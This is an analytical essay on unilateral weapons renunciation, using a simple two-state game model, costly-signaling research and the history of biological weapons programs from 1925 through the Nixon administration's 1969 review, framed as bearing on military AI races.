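# Giving up weapons programs unilaterally, and what it implies for military AI races

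## What renunciation means and when it makes sense

Unilateral renunciation is a state's decision to give up a kind of weapon without requiring any other state to do the same. The best-known case began on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the US program had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. The Soviet Union later joined the United States in a treaty against such weapons while secretly building the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States never reversed its decision, even after it came to suspect the Soviet program and later learned that it existed.

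That history fits badly with the race argument, the claim that a state must build a weapon because someone else will build it anyway. Another state did build this weapon, on an enormous scale, and the United States still saw no reason to restart its own program. Either the United States was careless for decades or the race argument is missing a premise. The answer matters because people now make the same argument about military AI, meaning AI used by armed forces for anything from intelligence analysis to weapons that select their own targets.

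### Terms

A biological weapon spreads disease using living organisms or viruses. A chemical weapon, such as nerve gas, harms through poisoning. Toxins fall between the two because living things produce them, but they poison rather than infect. The United States did not add toxins to its renunciation until February 1970, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), uses the wider term "unilateral initiative" for any step by which one state, or a group of states, reduces or eliminates weapons without necessarily demanding anything in return. A renunciation is a step of this kind that is meant to last, while a moratorium is a declared halt that the state can end at any time. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear tests was to run from 6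 August to 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also refrained. Russia's 2019 moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles was over by March 2026.

A treaty ban binds every state that joins it to the same rule. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, in force since 1997, provides for them. Inspection is one form of verification, which is how one state checks that another is keeping its word.

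A state that renounces a weapon without a treaty has no inspectors to confirm it, but its rivals can still watch it. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia made parallel pledges to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, are certain that the United States did so, because its military planning and purchasing are open enough for outsiders to tell. They think Russia probably did too, but they are much less confident. Sometimes the best evidence is that a rival has little motive to break its pledge. Russia still runs the enrichment plants that once made uranium for its bombs, but it already has so much of this uranium that Patton and Podvig see little reason to doubt its moratorium on making more.

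Patton and Podvig propose that states go beyond ordinary openness and practice demonstrative verification, in which a state volunteers evidence, without a treaty, that it has done what it announced. Ordinary openness is weaker because the state decides what to open. They therefore want a clearly stated obligation, a published procedure that the state cannot adjust midway, and monitoring tools that anyone can use, such as commercial satellites.

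Their main example is a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It publishes the locations of all 300, along with a coded list of the 200 it says are empty. The code hides which silos are on the list and prevents the state from changing the list later. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, possibly a lottery, selects an entry, and about a day later the state opens that silo to satellite view. If 50 of the 200 "empty" silos held missiles, each draw would have a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie, and the state would have about a 6 percent chance of getting through ten draws undetected. This method suits silos because they are large, fixed and visible from above. A state that has stopped biological weapons work has much less to show, because that work goes on indoors.

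### Three claims in the race argument

"Someone else will build it anyway" sounds like one claim. As a reason for building, it needs three:

- The rival will build the weapon whatever we do.
- Going without it will cost us more than the program costs.
- Our building it makes the outcome better.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. The American quarrel over the hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1949, just after the first Soviet atomic test, illustrates this. A military memorandum that the US State Department later published called a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "intolerable". This is purely the claim about the harm of going without the weapon, and it does not depend on any forecast of what Soviet scientists would do.

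The General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, had opposed the weapon a few weeks before. The majority wrote that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used such a bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. Their case for going without the weapon therefore did not depend on Soviet restraint. President Harry Truman overruled them in January 1950.

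Proof that a rival is building a weapon does not show that the weapon would do much harm to a state that lacks it, or that a second program would reduce the harm. A second program can even increase the harm if the rival is building its weapon because it fears that program.

### A two-state model

A small model with made-up numbers makes the dependence on all three claims easier to see. Two states each decide whether to build a weapon or renounce it, without knowing what the other has decided. The advantage of being the only state with the weapon is *v*, the damage from going without it while the rival has it is *d*, and the cost of a program is *c*. If both build, the advantages cancel and each state is left with only the cost *c*. The table gives the results for one state, and the other faces the same table.

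| | Rival renounces | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State renounces** | 0 | −*d* |
| **State builds** | *v* − *c* | −*c* |

If *v* = 4, *d* = 6 and *c* = 3, the state builds whatever its rival does. If the rival renounces, building brings 4 − 3 = 1 and renouncing brings 0. If the rival builds, building brings −3 and renouncing brings −6. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and end up at −3, when both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better intelligence would not help, because each state would build even if it knew for certain that the other would not. An agreement could help if it made each state's restraint depend on the other's and included enough verification to catch cheating in time.

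A substitute is another weapon or defense that does the job of the one given up, as nuclear weapons did for biological ones. If both states have a substitute that removes 80 percent of *v* and *d*, then *v* falls to 0.8 and *d* to 1.2, while *c* stays at 3. Each state then does better by renouncing, whatever its rival does. If the rival renounces, building yields −2.2 and renouncing yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −3 and renouncing yields −1.2.

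The rival's program still harms the country that goes without one in this case, since −1.2 is worse than 0, but building a matching program would harm that country more. The race argument therefore fails here even if the rival will build anyway. The simplest explanation of American conduct after 1969 is that Soviet cheating did real harm, but a new American biological arsenal would have been a poor remedy for it.

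The rival will not necessarily renounce too, because *v* and *c* can differ between the two states. A government may put *v* well above *c* if it has a weaker substitute, a cheaper program or generals who expect a lot from the weapon. It will then build the weapon, while the other state reasonably does not.

With the starting numbers, any substitute that removes more than half of *v* and *d* makes renunciation the best choice whatever the rival does, so a substitute does not need to remove 80 percent. If it removes between a quarter and a half, the right choice depends on what the state believes.

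Take *v* = 2, *d* = 6 and *c* = 3 as an example of that situation. Against a rival that renounces, building brings −1, so the state would rather renounce. Against a rival that builds, building brings −3 and renouncing −6, so it would rather build. Let *p* be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that the rival builds. Renouncing is then worth −*pd* on average, and building is worth *v* − *c* − *pv*. Renouncing is better when

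*p* < (*c* − *v*) / (*d* − *v*),

which with these numbers is 1/4. A state should renounce only if it puts the chance that the rival builds below 25 percent.

Even a false rumor can lead both states to build. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a secret program, and renounces its own. Then it receives a report of such a program, and reports like this are twice as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the state's estimate rises to 33 percent, and it starts to build. The rival may have done nothing at all, but it will probably notice the new program, raise its own estimate above 25 percent, and start the kind of program it was rumored to have.

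Inspection can instead lower the state's estimate of the chance that a rival has a hidden program, even if inspectors might miss one. Suppose the estimate starts at 40 percent, too high for the state to renounce. If inspectors who would find a hidden program 70 percent of the time, and never raise a false alarm, find nothing, the estimate falls to about 17 percent. If they would find one only half the time, it falls to exactly 25 percent, where the state has no reason to prefer renouncing or not renouncing.

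With the same numbers, the claim that our building makes the outcome better can fail even when going without would hurt. Suppose the rival mostly reacts to the state, with a 10 percent chance of building if the state renounces and a 90 percent chance if it builds. Renouncing is then worth −0.6 and building −2.8. Going without against an armed rival would still be twice as bad as having the program, as the race argument holds, but the program is a mistake because it makes the rival much more likely to arm.

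### Making a promise believable

Sometimes a state that wants to renounce a weapon must also persuade its rival that it has done so. A promise is not enough, because a state that plans to cheat would make the same one. The standard answer is a costly signal, an action that a sincere state would be willing to take and an insincere one would avoid. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they expose themselves to a penalty that applies only if they go back on their word, for instance by making a commitment in front of voters who would punish a retreat. They sink costs when they take on a burden at the outset that they bear whatever happens afterwards, as in mobilizing troops. In the case of renunciation, a president could tie their hands by announcing the decision on television and sink costs by destroying the stockpile.

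Fearon was mainly interested in threats, where a state wants to look determined, whereas renunciation calls for reassurance. With the last set of numbers, a sincere state gets 0 if the rival believes it, because both renounce, and −3 if not, because both build. Being believed is therefore worth 3 to it. A cheat with *v* = 4 that plans to build in secret gets 1 if the rival believes it, because it builds alone, and −3 if not, so being believed is worth 4. The cheat would therefore spend more than the sincere state on any signal that costs both the same, which means such a signal can't prove sincerity.

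The signal has to hurt a cheat more than a sincere state. Destroying production plants can do this, since a sincere state loses only what it no longer wants, while a cheat has to rebuild everything in secret. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found more generally that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

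Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the other side does. Reducible costs are those a state bears at once but can recover by keeping its word. Converting a weapons plant to civilian research comes close to a reducible cost, because the state recovers its outlay only if the plant stays civilian. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. If that carries over to disarmament, conversion may be persuasive even when it costs little.

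It is less certain that real leaders read signals this way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs raised the members' estimates of a state's resolve, but some members were much harder to convince than others, and the difference was related to their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. So demolishing a factory may convince one foreign minister but not another. It is also uncertain how often states send such signals. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that in practice states avoid tying their hands.

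Most of this work concerns threats. There is little evidence on reassurance, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) point out, and theorists disagree widely about it. Offensive realists think that states have to assume the worst about each other, which would leave *p* permanently too high for anyone to renounce in the delicate case. Their opponents think that well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal that gives up enough to be credible without being too risky to send.

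### Small steps and whole renunciations

The psychologist Charles Osgood made a more cautious proposal in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He suggested that one side in the Cold War begin a series of conciliatory steps, announce them openly and invite the other side to respond. Each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country that took it. If the other side responded, the next step could be bolder. Osgood called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, President John F. Kennedy knew the book and acted in its spirit in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The center attributes the initiative to Kennedy's view that mistrust was distorting how each side saw the other's proposals, even where their interests overlapped.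 A treaty banning such tests followed within two months.

In the model, Osgood's method divides one large risk into several small ones. A state that gives up a program in six equal parts risks a loss of 1 at each step instead of 6 at once, and it can stop if the rival fails to respond. But a small, reversible step is also a weak signal, because a state that plans to cheat loses little by taking it. Bidgood and Revill recommend nearly the opposite to states that hope for reciprocation: measures that require real sacrifice and are hard to undo. I do not see how a single measure could fully combine the low risk of Osgood's steps with the stronger signal of these measures. Osgood's method also depends on seeing the rival's response, and a rival that responds by shutting down part of a secret program cannot be seen doing so.

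Cold War writers sometimes conflated such steps with giving up all of one's arms. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a critique from that period, argued that an initiative is much narrower than unilateral disarmament. The American decision of 1969 fits neither description well, because it gave up one class of weapon completely but left the nuclear arsenal untouched.

As Bidgood and Revill set it out, the general case for acting alone rests mostly on speed and flexibility. A government can decide and act without years of negotiation. States with very different arsenals can each give up what suits them, which is hard to write into a treaty. Even a measure that a state takes purely for its own benefit may improve relations. But a rival may not reciprocate and may dismiss the move as propaganda, and there is usually no agreed way to verify it. The state can also reverse its decision as quickly as it made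 it, which may leave matters less stable than before.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on which version of the model applies. A rival's refusal to reciprocate is merely disappointing if a good substitute exists, but it can ruin the policy if the choice depends on beliefs.

Bidgood and Revill conclude that unilateral measures may stand a better chance once weapons development has leveled off. In one of their cases, Gorbachev began a nuclear test moratorium in 1985 and extended it several times, but the United States, which was in the middle of developing new weapons, did not reciprocate. The Reagan administration saw the moratorium as propaganda, partly because some officials believed that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of testing and was giving up nothing. In another case, President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to short-range nuclear weapons in September 1991, when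 both countries were finishing their modernization of nuclear forces. He had first sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him personally. Gorbachev answered with cuts of his own about a week after the announcement.

That seems plausible, but three cases, all American or Soviet, are not enough to establish it. Relations between the two countries were also far warmer in 1991, and Bidgood and Revill say they cannot tell whether the telephone call, the friendship or the size of the cuts made the difference.

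### Accidents, third states and factions

The model does not include accidents. Its *c* is the price of a program, but a program can also leak, lose material to thieves or injure people who live nearby. Counting this harm can change whether a state should build. In the first set of numbers, where both states build, adding an expected accident harm of 1.5 to each program raises *c* to 4.5. The advantage of being the only builder is then smaller than *c*, and a state should renounce if it puts the chance that the rival builds below 25 percent. However, some of the harm would fall on other countries, and a government may not count that part.

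The model also leaves out third states. A great power that proves a cheap weapon effective helps every government that cannot afford an expensive one. Bidgood and Revill list this worry among the likely influences on the American decision, and they cite a 1964 Central Intelligence Agency estimate that any reasonably modern state would meet few obstacles in acquiring at least some biological or chemical capability. A country whose lead rests on nuclear weapons therefore has a reason not to advertise the alternative, even if its main rival is certain to build. But third states can also weaken the case for renouncing. The model gives both states 0 when both renounce, which could be far too high if a third state builds.

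Finally, the model treats each state as a single decision-maker with one set of numbers. Governments contain factions, and the spending that a treasury counts as a cost, *c*, is a weapons laboratory's budget. The officers who run a program may value the weapon far more than the ministers who pay for it, and they may also supply the intelligence estimates of what the rival is doing. One part of a government can sign a ban in good faith while another prepares to break it. A rival's *p* is then partly an estimate of which faction in the other government will prevail, and a costly signal may reach the diplomats without convincing the people who control the laboratories.

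## Fear of rival programs, 1925 to 1968

Between the two world wars, several governments started biological weapons programs because they believed a rival had one. Historians can now compare many of those beliefs with what the rival was actually doing, so the period is a good test of the race argument.

### The Geneva Protocol

No treaty prohibited these programs. The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925 and in force from 1928, bans the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points out that it left states free to develop, produce and stockpile these weapons.

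The Protocol came out of a conference on the arms trade, where the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that the ban would leave them unable to match a neighbor that had one. Delegates also worried about Soviet Russia, which was absent and could threaten states that kept to the rules. The conference had no mandate to negotiate disarmament, so it settled for a ban on use. General Sosnkowski of Poland persuaded the delegates to include bacteriological warfare, arguing that a state could make such weapons more cheaply than gas and "with absolute secrecy". That secrecy also gave reason to doubt that anyone could check a ban, and the Protocol contains no means of verification.

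The Protocol's parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders explains that this makes it a contract: if one side in a war uses the weapons, the other may reply in kind, and the ban does not protect colonies, insurgents or states that never joined. Many governments stated this in formal reservations. France declared in 1926 that its obligations would lapse toward any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. In practice, the Protocol became a pledge not to use the weapons first, and a state could keep that pledge while still wanting a stockpile for retaliation.

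The Protocol encouraged some of the interest it was meant to discourage. Davison (2005), in *The Role of Scientific Discovery in the Establishment of the First Biological Weapons Programmes*, reports that in Japan the Protocol was taken as confirmation that the weapons were useful. According to the notes in *Primary Documents*, Japan and the United States both signed it, but neither had ratified it by the Second World War.

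### The Soviet program begins

The Red Army set up a Military Chemical Agency in 1925 under Yakov Fishman, who soon opened a small biological laboratory in Moscow. In 1928 Fishman reported that biological warfare was feasible, and a secret decree then ordered an offensive and a defensive program (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, stresses that when the Soviet program began, neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy and no other country had a biological weapons program. France is a partial exception because it had done offensive research until 1926, but little of that work continued by 1928. The Soviet program, which later became the largest in the world, therefore does not seem to have begun as a response to another country's.

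Zilinskas suggests that the Soviet biological weapons program grew out of recent Russian experience. Disease had caused more casualties than weapons in each of Russia's last three major wars, and Soviet territory had 20 to 30 million cases of typhus between 1918 and 1922. Russian troops had also suffered badly from German gas. These are plausible motives, but the documents that might confirm them are still secret.

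Stalin's purges removed Fishman in 1937, along with many other microbiologists, some of whom the secret police put to work in prison laboratories. In February 1938 the defense commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that the Soviet Union would keep to the Protocol but was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteriological weapons against an enemy that used them first. The Soviet leadership considered this a serious indiscretion. Western newspapers reported the speech, but according to Zilinskas, Western intelligence agencies knew very little about the Soviet program between the wars. They were more worried about Germany.

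### Fear of Germany

That worry had some basis. From 1915 to 1918 the German General Staff ran a secret campaign to infect horses and other livestock that neutral countries were supplying to the Allies. The General Staff had refused requests to use disease against people.

France reacted first. In a 1922 report, André Trillat, who directed the navy's chemical research laboratory, emphasized intelligence about German research, and French experiments followed for several years. The work slowed from 1927 to 1934. Davison attributes the slowdown to France's commitment to the Protocol, but also cites the historian Olivier Lepick's finding that the early program had depended on a few dedicated scientists and lacked firm political support.

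In 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed published what he presented as evidence of German biological weapons research, including secret tests in the Paris Metro and the London Underground. France revived its program the next year, as its relations with Germany worsened. In Britain, Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, asked three leading medical scientists to assess Steed's documents. They were cautious about the contents but pointed out that the Underground was vulnerable. The government then set up a committee on bacteriological warfare in 1936. Few people in Canada had taken an interest in the subject before Steed's article. Frederick Banting, one of the discoverers of insulin, began pressing for a Canadian program in 1937 and eventually won approval for limited experiments.

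The scientists' reply to Hankey shows that weak evidence about a rival can still lead to a program. They had little reason to raise their estimate of *p*, the chance that Germany was building the weapon, but they confirmed that *d*, the damage from an attack, could be large. When *d* is large and there is no good substitute, even a small *p* can justify building.

American officials were harder to persuade. In September 1939 army officers and public health officials met and judged the immediate threat from biological warfare to be minimal. They changed their minds as the war spread and intelligence reports indicated that Germany and Japan thought such warfare feasible. The United States set up its program in 1943.

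In March 1944 the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, approved an initial order for 500,000 anthrax bombs. He agreed with the military chiefs that if an enemy used such weapons, "the only deterrent would be our power to retaliate". *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*, part of a later debate about the order, defends Britain's decision to keep it secret, arguing that an announcement could have provoked an attack or made the enemy redouble its efforts. But a weapon cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it. The argument for secrecy also implies that a British program, once known, might have sped up a German one.

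### What Germany had

Most historians have concluded that Germany had no offensive program. The fullest study is by the biologist Erhard Geissler, who found German work between the wars "sporadic, incomplete and largely unsupported by the leadership", as Davison reports. Germany opened its first biological weapons laboratories in 1940, and in 1942 Hitler banned everything except defensive research. Some scientists did offensive work under that cover, but Geissler thought it was too little to amount to a program. Geissler and Guillemin add in *German flooding of the Pontine Marshes in World War II* that Hitler consistently kept to the Geneva Protocol. Nobody is sure why he issued the ban. Scientific American's *The Nazis' Biowarfare Program at Dachau* mentions speculation that the reason was his being gassed in the First World War or a phobia of microbes.

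Klaus Reinhardt has challenged this picture with documents from an SS research institute at Dachau, which he believes did offensive work. National Geographic (2014) reports that most historians consider the institute defensive, and quotes the view that any offensive work there was many steps away from a usable weapon. The Trench's *Debunking the myth of Nazi mosquito-borne biological weapons* also sides with Geissler, although its author oversaw the publication of Geissler's study and so is not neutral. The dispute is about whether Germany had a small secret project, and neither side claims that it had the extensive program the Allies feared.

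Allied intelligence was therefore right that some Germans were interested in biological weapons, but wrong about their progress. The American program began the year after Hitler's ban. British intelligence reports from the 1920s and 1930s had also named Italy and the Soviet Union. According to Zilinskas, Italy had no offensive program, while the Soviet program was among the two largest in the world by the time the war began.

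### Japan

The other large program was Japan's. An army doctor, Ishii Shiro, lobbied for it from the late 1920s, and it eventually employed more than 10,000 people. Its staff killed thousands of prisoners in experiments, and its units spread disease in China from 1939 to 1942. The program also had a defensive rationale, since the Japanese believed China and the Soviet Union were carrying out biological sabotage against their forces.

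According to Davison, Japanese troops fired biological shells at Soviet soldiers during a border war in the summer of 1939, little more than a year after Voroshilov's public threat to retaliate. Disease struck both armies, but poor sanitation is the likelier cause, and the Soviet command may not have known it was under biological attack. In this one case, a real arsenal and an open threat failed to prevent an attack. Japan cut back its field attacks in China after 1942 because Ishii's successor preferred laboratory experiments on prisoners, not because of deterrence.

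### Britain gives up its offensive work

Britain came out of the Second World War with a small biological stockpile and a large chemical one. A minister later told Parliament that biological production had ended in 1943 and chemical production in 1945, in both cases because stocks were sufficient (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, 1992). But the discovery of German nerve agents at the end of the war gave Britain a new weapon to consider. *The British nerve agent debate* (King, 2019) describes three decades of secret argument over whether to acquire nerve agents for first use, keep them as a deterrent or seek disarmament, often with ministers on one side and defense officials on the other.

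The biological program had no such dramatic quarrel. A review of Brian Balmer's history, *Britain and Biological Warfare*, describes repeated delays, shortages of money and a gradual shift from offensive to defensive work.

In July 1956 the Defence Committee of Anthony Eden's Cabinet decided to give up offensive chemical and biological capabilities. The best evidence of its motives comes from Ministry of Defence guidelines on which old files to keep closed, later reported in The Independent's *Cabinet defied over chemical warfare*. According to the guidelines, the files often show that "the motivation for UK abandonment was economic", despite the later emphasis on Britain's enthusiasm for arms control.

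Britain could save money more easily because it was acquiring nuclear weapons as a substitute. A British Academy chronology records that the Cabinet agreed to make a hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and that the first operational Valiant bombers, which could carry nuclear weapons, arrived in July 1956, the month of the committee's decision. Britain also had an ally with its own arsenal. In March 1960 the MP William Warbey challenged the government over a nerve gas that he said Britain had developed and the United States was about to put into full production (Hansard, 1960). In the model's terms, nuclear weapons and the American alliance reduced *v* and *d* while the budget made *c* harder to bear, which favored renunciation regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

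However, Britain did not renounce these weapons publicly. In November 1955 the defense minister, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that disclosing policy on them would not be in the public interest, according to Hansard (1955). The government did not announce the 1956 decision either. Ministers did not immediately order officials to carry it out, and officials took more than a decade to do so. The guidelines mention an agreement from this period to make 200 to 400 tons of nerve agent. The Independent calls this secret defiance of the Cabinet, while the guidelines describe it more mildly as reluctance. It is hard to tell how much was resistance and how much was ordinary delay.

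In 1963 the Defence Committee reversed course and decided that Britain should again be able to retaliate with chemical weapons. New intelligence, new research and pressure from NATO all contributed. Britain had also cancelled a range of planned battlefield nuclear warheads by then, so its substitute for chemical weapons was weaker than it had looked in 1956. But Britain never built the new chemical arsenal, and according to King, the military chiefs stopped calling for one in 1976. In 1968 news leaked that Britain had no chemical stockpile, and the ministries argued over whether that fact was worth keeping secret.

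Later governments presented the decision of the 1950s as a unilateral act of restraint. When an MP asked in 1983 how the Soviet Union had responded, a minister answered that it had kept its chemical weapons and was adding to them, according to Hansard (1983). This is weak evidence of how rivals respond when a country gives up a weapon, because Moscow could not respond to a decision that nobody had announced.

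### How often the feared program was real

The table compares the main fears of the period with what Davison and Zilinskas report about each rival.

| State and period | Rival it feared | Did the rival have an offensive program? |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1922 and 1935 | Germany | No |
| Britain, 1934–40 | Germany | No |
| Canada, 1937–40 | Germany | No |
| United States, 1941–43 | Germany and Japan | Germany no, Japan yes |
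| Soviet Union, 1941–45 | Germany | No |
| Germany, 1920s to 1945 | France and the Soviet Union, later also Britain, Canada and the United States | Yes |
| Soviet Union, after 1945 | United States, Britain and Canada | Yes |

Five states started or expanded programs partly because they feared a German program that did not exist. Germany's fears of rival programs were largely correct, but it was the only major power in the table that never built an offensive program. So whether a state's rivals were actually building the weapon is a poor guide to whether that state built it in these years.

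Germany does not seem to have suffered much from going without biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet official, claimed that the Red Army used disease against German troops near Stalingrad in 1942, but NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that outside experts have challenged this. China is a much better example for the argument in favor of racing, because Japan attacked it repeatedly with biological weapons and it could not reply in kind. A Chinese arsenal might have deterred Japan, though the Soviet arsenal did not in 1939.

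Building a program did sometimes affect the rival, but mostly by encouraging it. When Germany defeated France in 1940, it captured records of the biological weapons program that France had built out of fear of Germany. The records convinced Heinrich Kliewe, a leading German bacteriologist, that biological warfare was viable, which strengthened the case for a German program. Hitler's ban kept that case from prevailing.

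The Soviet Union had no such ban, and its program grew after 1945. Zilinskas gives three reasons for the growth. Soviet troops had captured staff from the Japanese program in Manchuria, and Soviet leaders had learned of the joint American, British and Canadian work. They had also read Theodor Rosebury, an American scientist who had worked in the wartime program and published an article and a book about biological warfare. Some Soviet weapons scientists later said in interviews that Rosebury's writings were the main reason for the expansion of the 1950s. Zilinskas says only that Soviet leaders might have wanted to match the Allied programs.

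By the late 1960s the Soviet program was stagnating. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons far superior, and Soviet biology had not recovered from the decades in which Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the program, claimed that the military command considered closing it. But according to Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, a top-secret decree in August 1967 reviewed evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological program and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Garthoff found only a reference to the decree in an archive index, so its exact wording is unknown. If his account is right, the American program gave Moscow a reason to continue developing weapons that its generals had begun to doubt.

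## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 to 1972

Several accidents and disputes made the American chemical and biological programs unpopular in 1968 and 1969, although none involved a biological weapon. In March 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah accidentally killed 3,000 sheep grazing nearby, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The public also learned that the army was sinking old chemical munitions at sea. In July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American depot on the Japanese island of Okinawa, which the United States still governed, and injured more than 20 people.

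American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In an April 1969 editorial, recorded in the chronology CBW Events, the New York Times argued that this violated the spirit of the Geneva Protocol, if not its letter. It told Congress to start scrutinizing the programs. A group of non-aligned states drafted a UN resolution that interpreted the Protocol as covering both tear gas and herbicides. At home, 5,000 scientists signed a petition for a full review of American policy and an end to the use of herbicides in Vietnam, as Bidgood and Revill recount.

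### The review

The criticism worried Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary. On 30 April 1969 he asked for an immediate study by the National Security Council, where the president and his senior advisers discuss foreign and military policy. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered it on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). In an October draft of the resulting report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), officials admitted that the United States had run a biological warfare program since the Second World War without a fully developed national policy.

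The President's Science Advisory Committee finished its own study that summer. It found biological weapons potent and fairly cheap, but also slow, unreliable in the field, unpredictable and hard to store. The committee recommended that the United States renounce them, stop buying material for them and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed this advice in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October, summarized in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001). DuBridge wanted extensive publicity for any renunciation, because inconsistent policy had left the public deeply skeptical.

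The Pentagon could not agree on an answer and produced two contradictory papers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, defended the existing program, while Laird's civilian staff doubted its military value. Laird intervened in August, according to the document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. He reminded an assistant secretary that he had requested the study himself, told him to include the views of every interested part of the department, and asked for a say in the main papers as they were drafted. The Pentagon's contribution was so late that Kissinger extended the deadline to October. Laird's office eventually recommended giving up everything except defensive research.

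Kissinger also heard from Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) says the two men ran into each other at an airport. Meselson gave Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had limited uses. In September he circulated a paper on the United States and the Geneva Protocol, which the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists among the key documents. Meselson's influence is hard to judge because the science advisers and Laird's staff came to the same conclusion.

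The review left Nixon with four main options. He could keep a full biological capability, keep only weapons meant to incapacitate, limit the program to offensive and defensive research, or limit it to defensive research alone. According to a National Security Council staff summary, every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option.

### The Joint Chiefs' case

The council met on the afternoon of 18 November. Mauroni (2014) reprints the minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. Nixon began by calling the subject "difficult and unpleasant" and admitting that they knew little about it. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then argued for keeping the biological program.

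Wheeler thought the program's main value was deterrence. If deterrence failed, the United States would have a modest ability to reply in kind. Without that ability, it would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, and a nuclear reply could escalate. The program also cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas could start production in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Since it was hard to verify what an enemy had, the Chiefs wanted to keep both the stockpile and the option of producing more.

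A country that needs two or three years to rebuild a weapon also needs two or three years' warning, and American intelligence could not guarantee that warning. At a preparatory meeting on 30 October, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, said that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" to determine whether a country could produce biological weapons. The CIA's representative agreed, according to the minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). The agency knew of Soviet bloc exercises with chemical weapons but had no information about biological ones. Kissinger said a Czech chemist had told him of a major effort, but he was not sure whether the chemist meant chemical or biological weapons.

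Vannoy also found a weakness in the idea that nuclear weapons were an adequate substitute for biological ones. If the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological arsenal without a comparable weapon of its own. Nixon was about to begin talks on such limits, so this was a reasonable concern.

### The replies

DuBridge replied that the biological arsenal was of little use for retaliation. An attack might take two weeks to show its effects, and a biological response might take another two weeks. Nobody was sure how the disease would spread. If the United States had to escalate, he preferred chemical weapons to nuclear ones. Laird said that biological weapons did not deter. In October, Kissinger had asked why the United States would need biological weapons in a war in which it was already using nuclear weapons, and Vannoy had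 answered that it depended on how much destruction the United States wanted.

Wheeler's point about cost was harder to answer. In the two-state model, a substitute that cut the advantage *v* to 0.8 and the damage *d* to 1.2 made renunciation the better choice, but that was with a program cost *c* of 3. If *c* is only 0.5, the state does better to build whatever its rival does, because a weapon that is almost free is worth having even if it is only slightly useful. To answer him, Wheeler's opponents had to show that biological weapons were nearly useless to the United States or that they cost more than the budget suggested.

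The council staff found no clear military use for lethal biological weapons, and saw a possible use for incapacitating ones only if the United States struck first against a poorly defended enemy that could not escalate. Vannoy gave the example of capturing an island, but the science office's representative replied that there was little data showing that the weapons would work even then.

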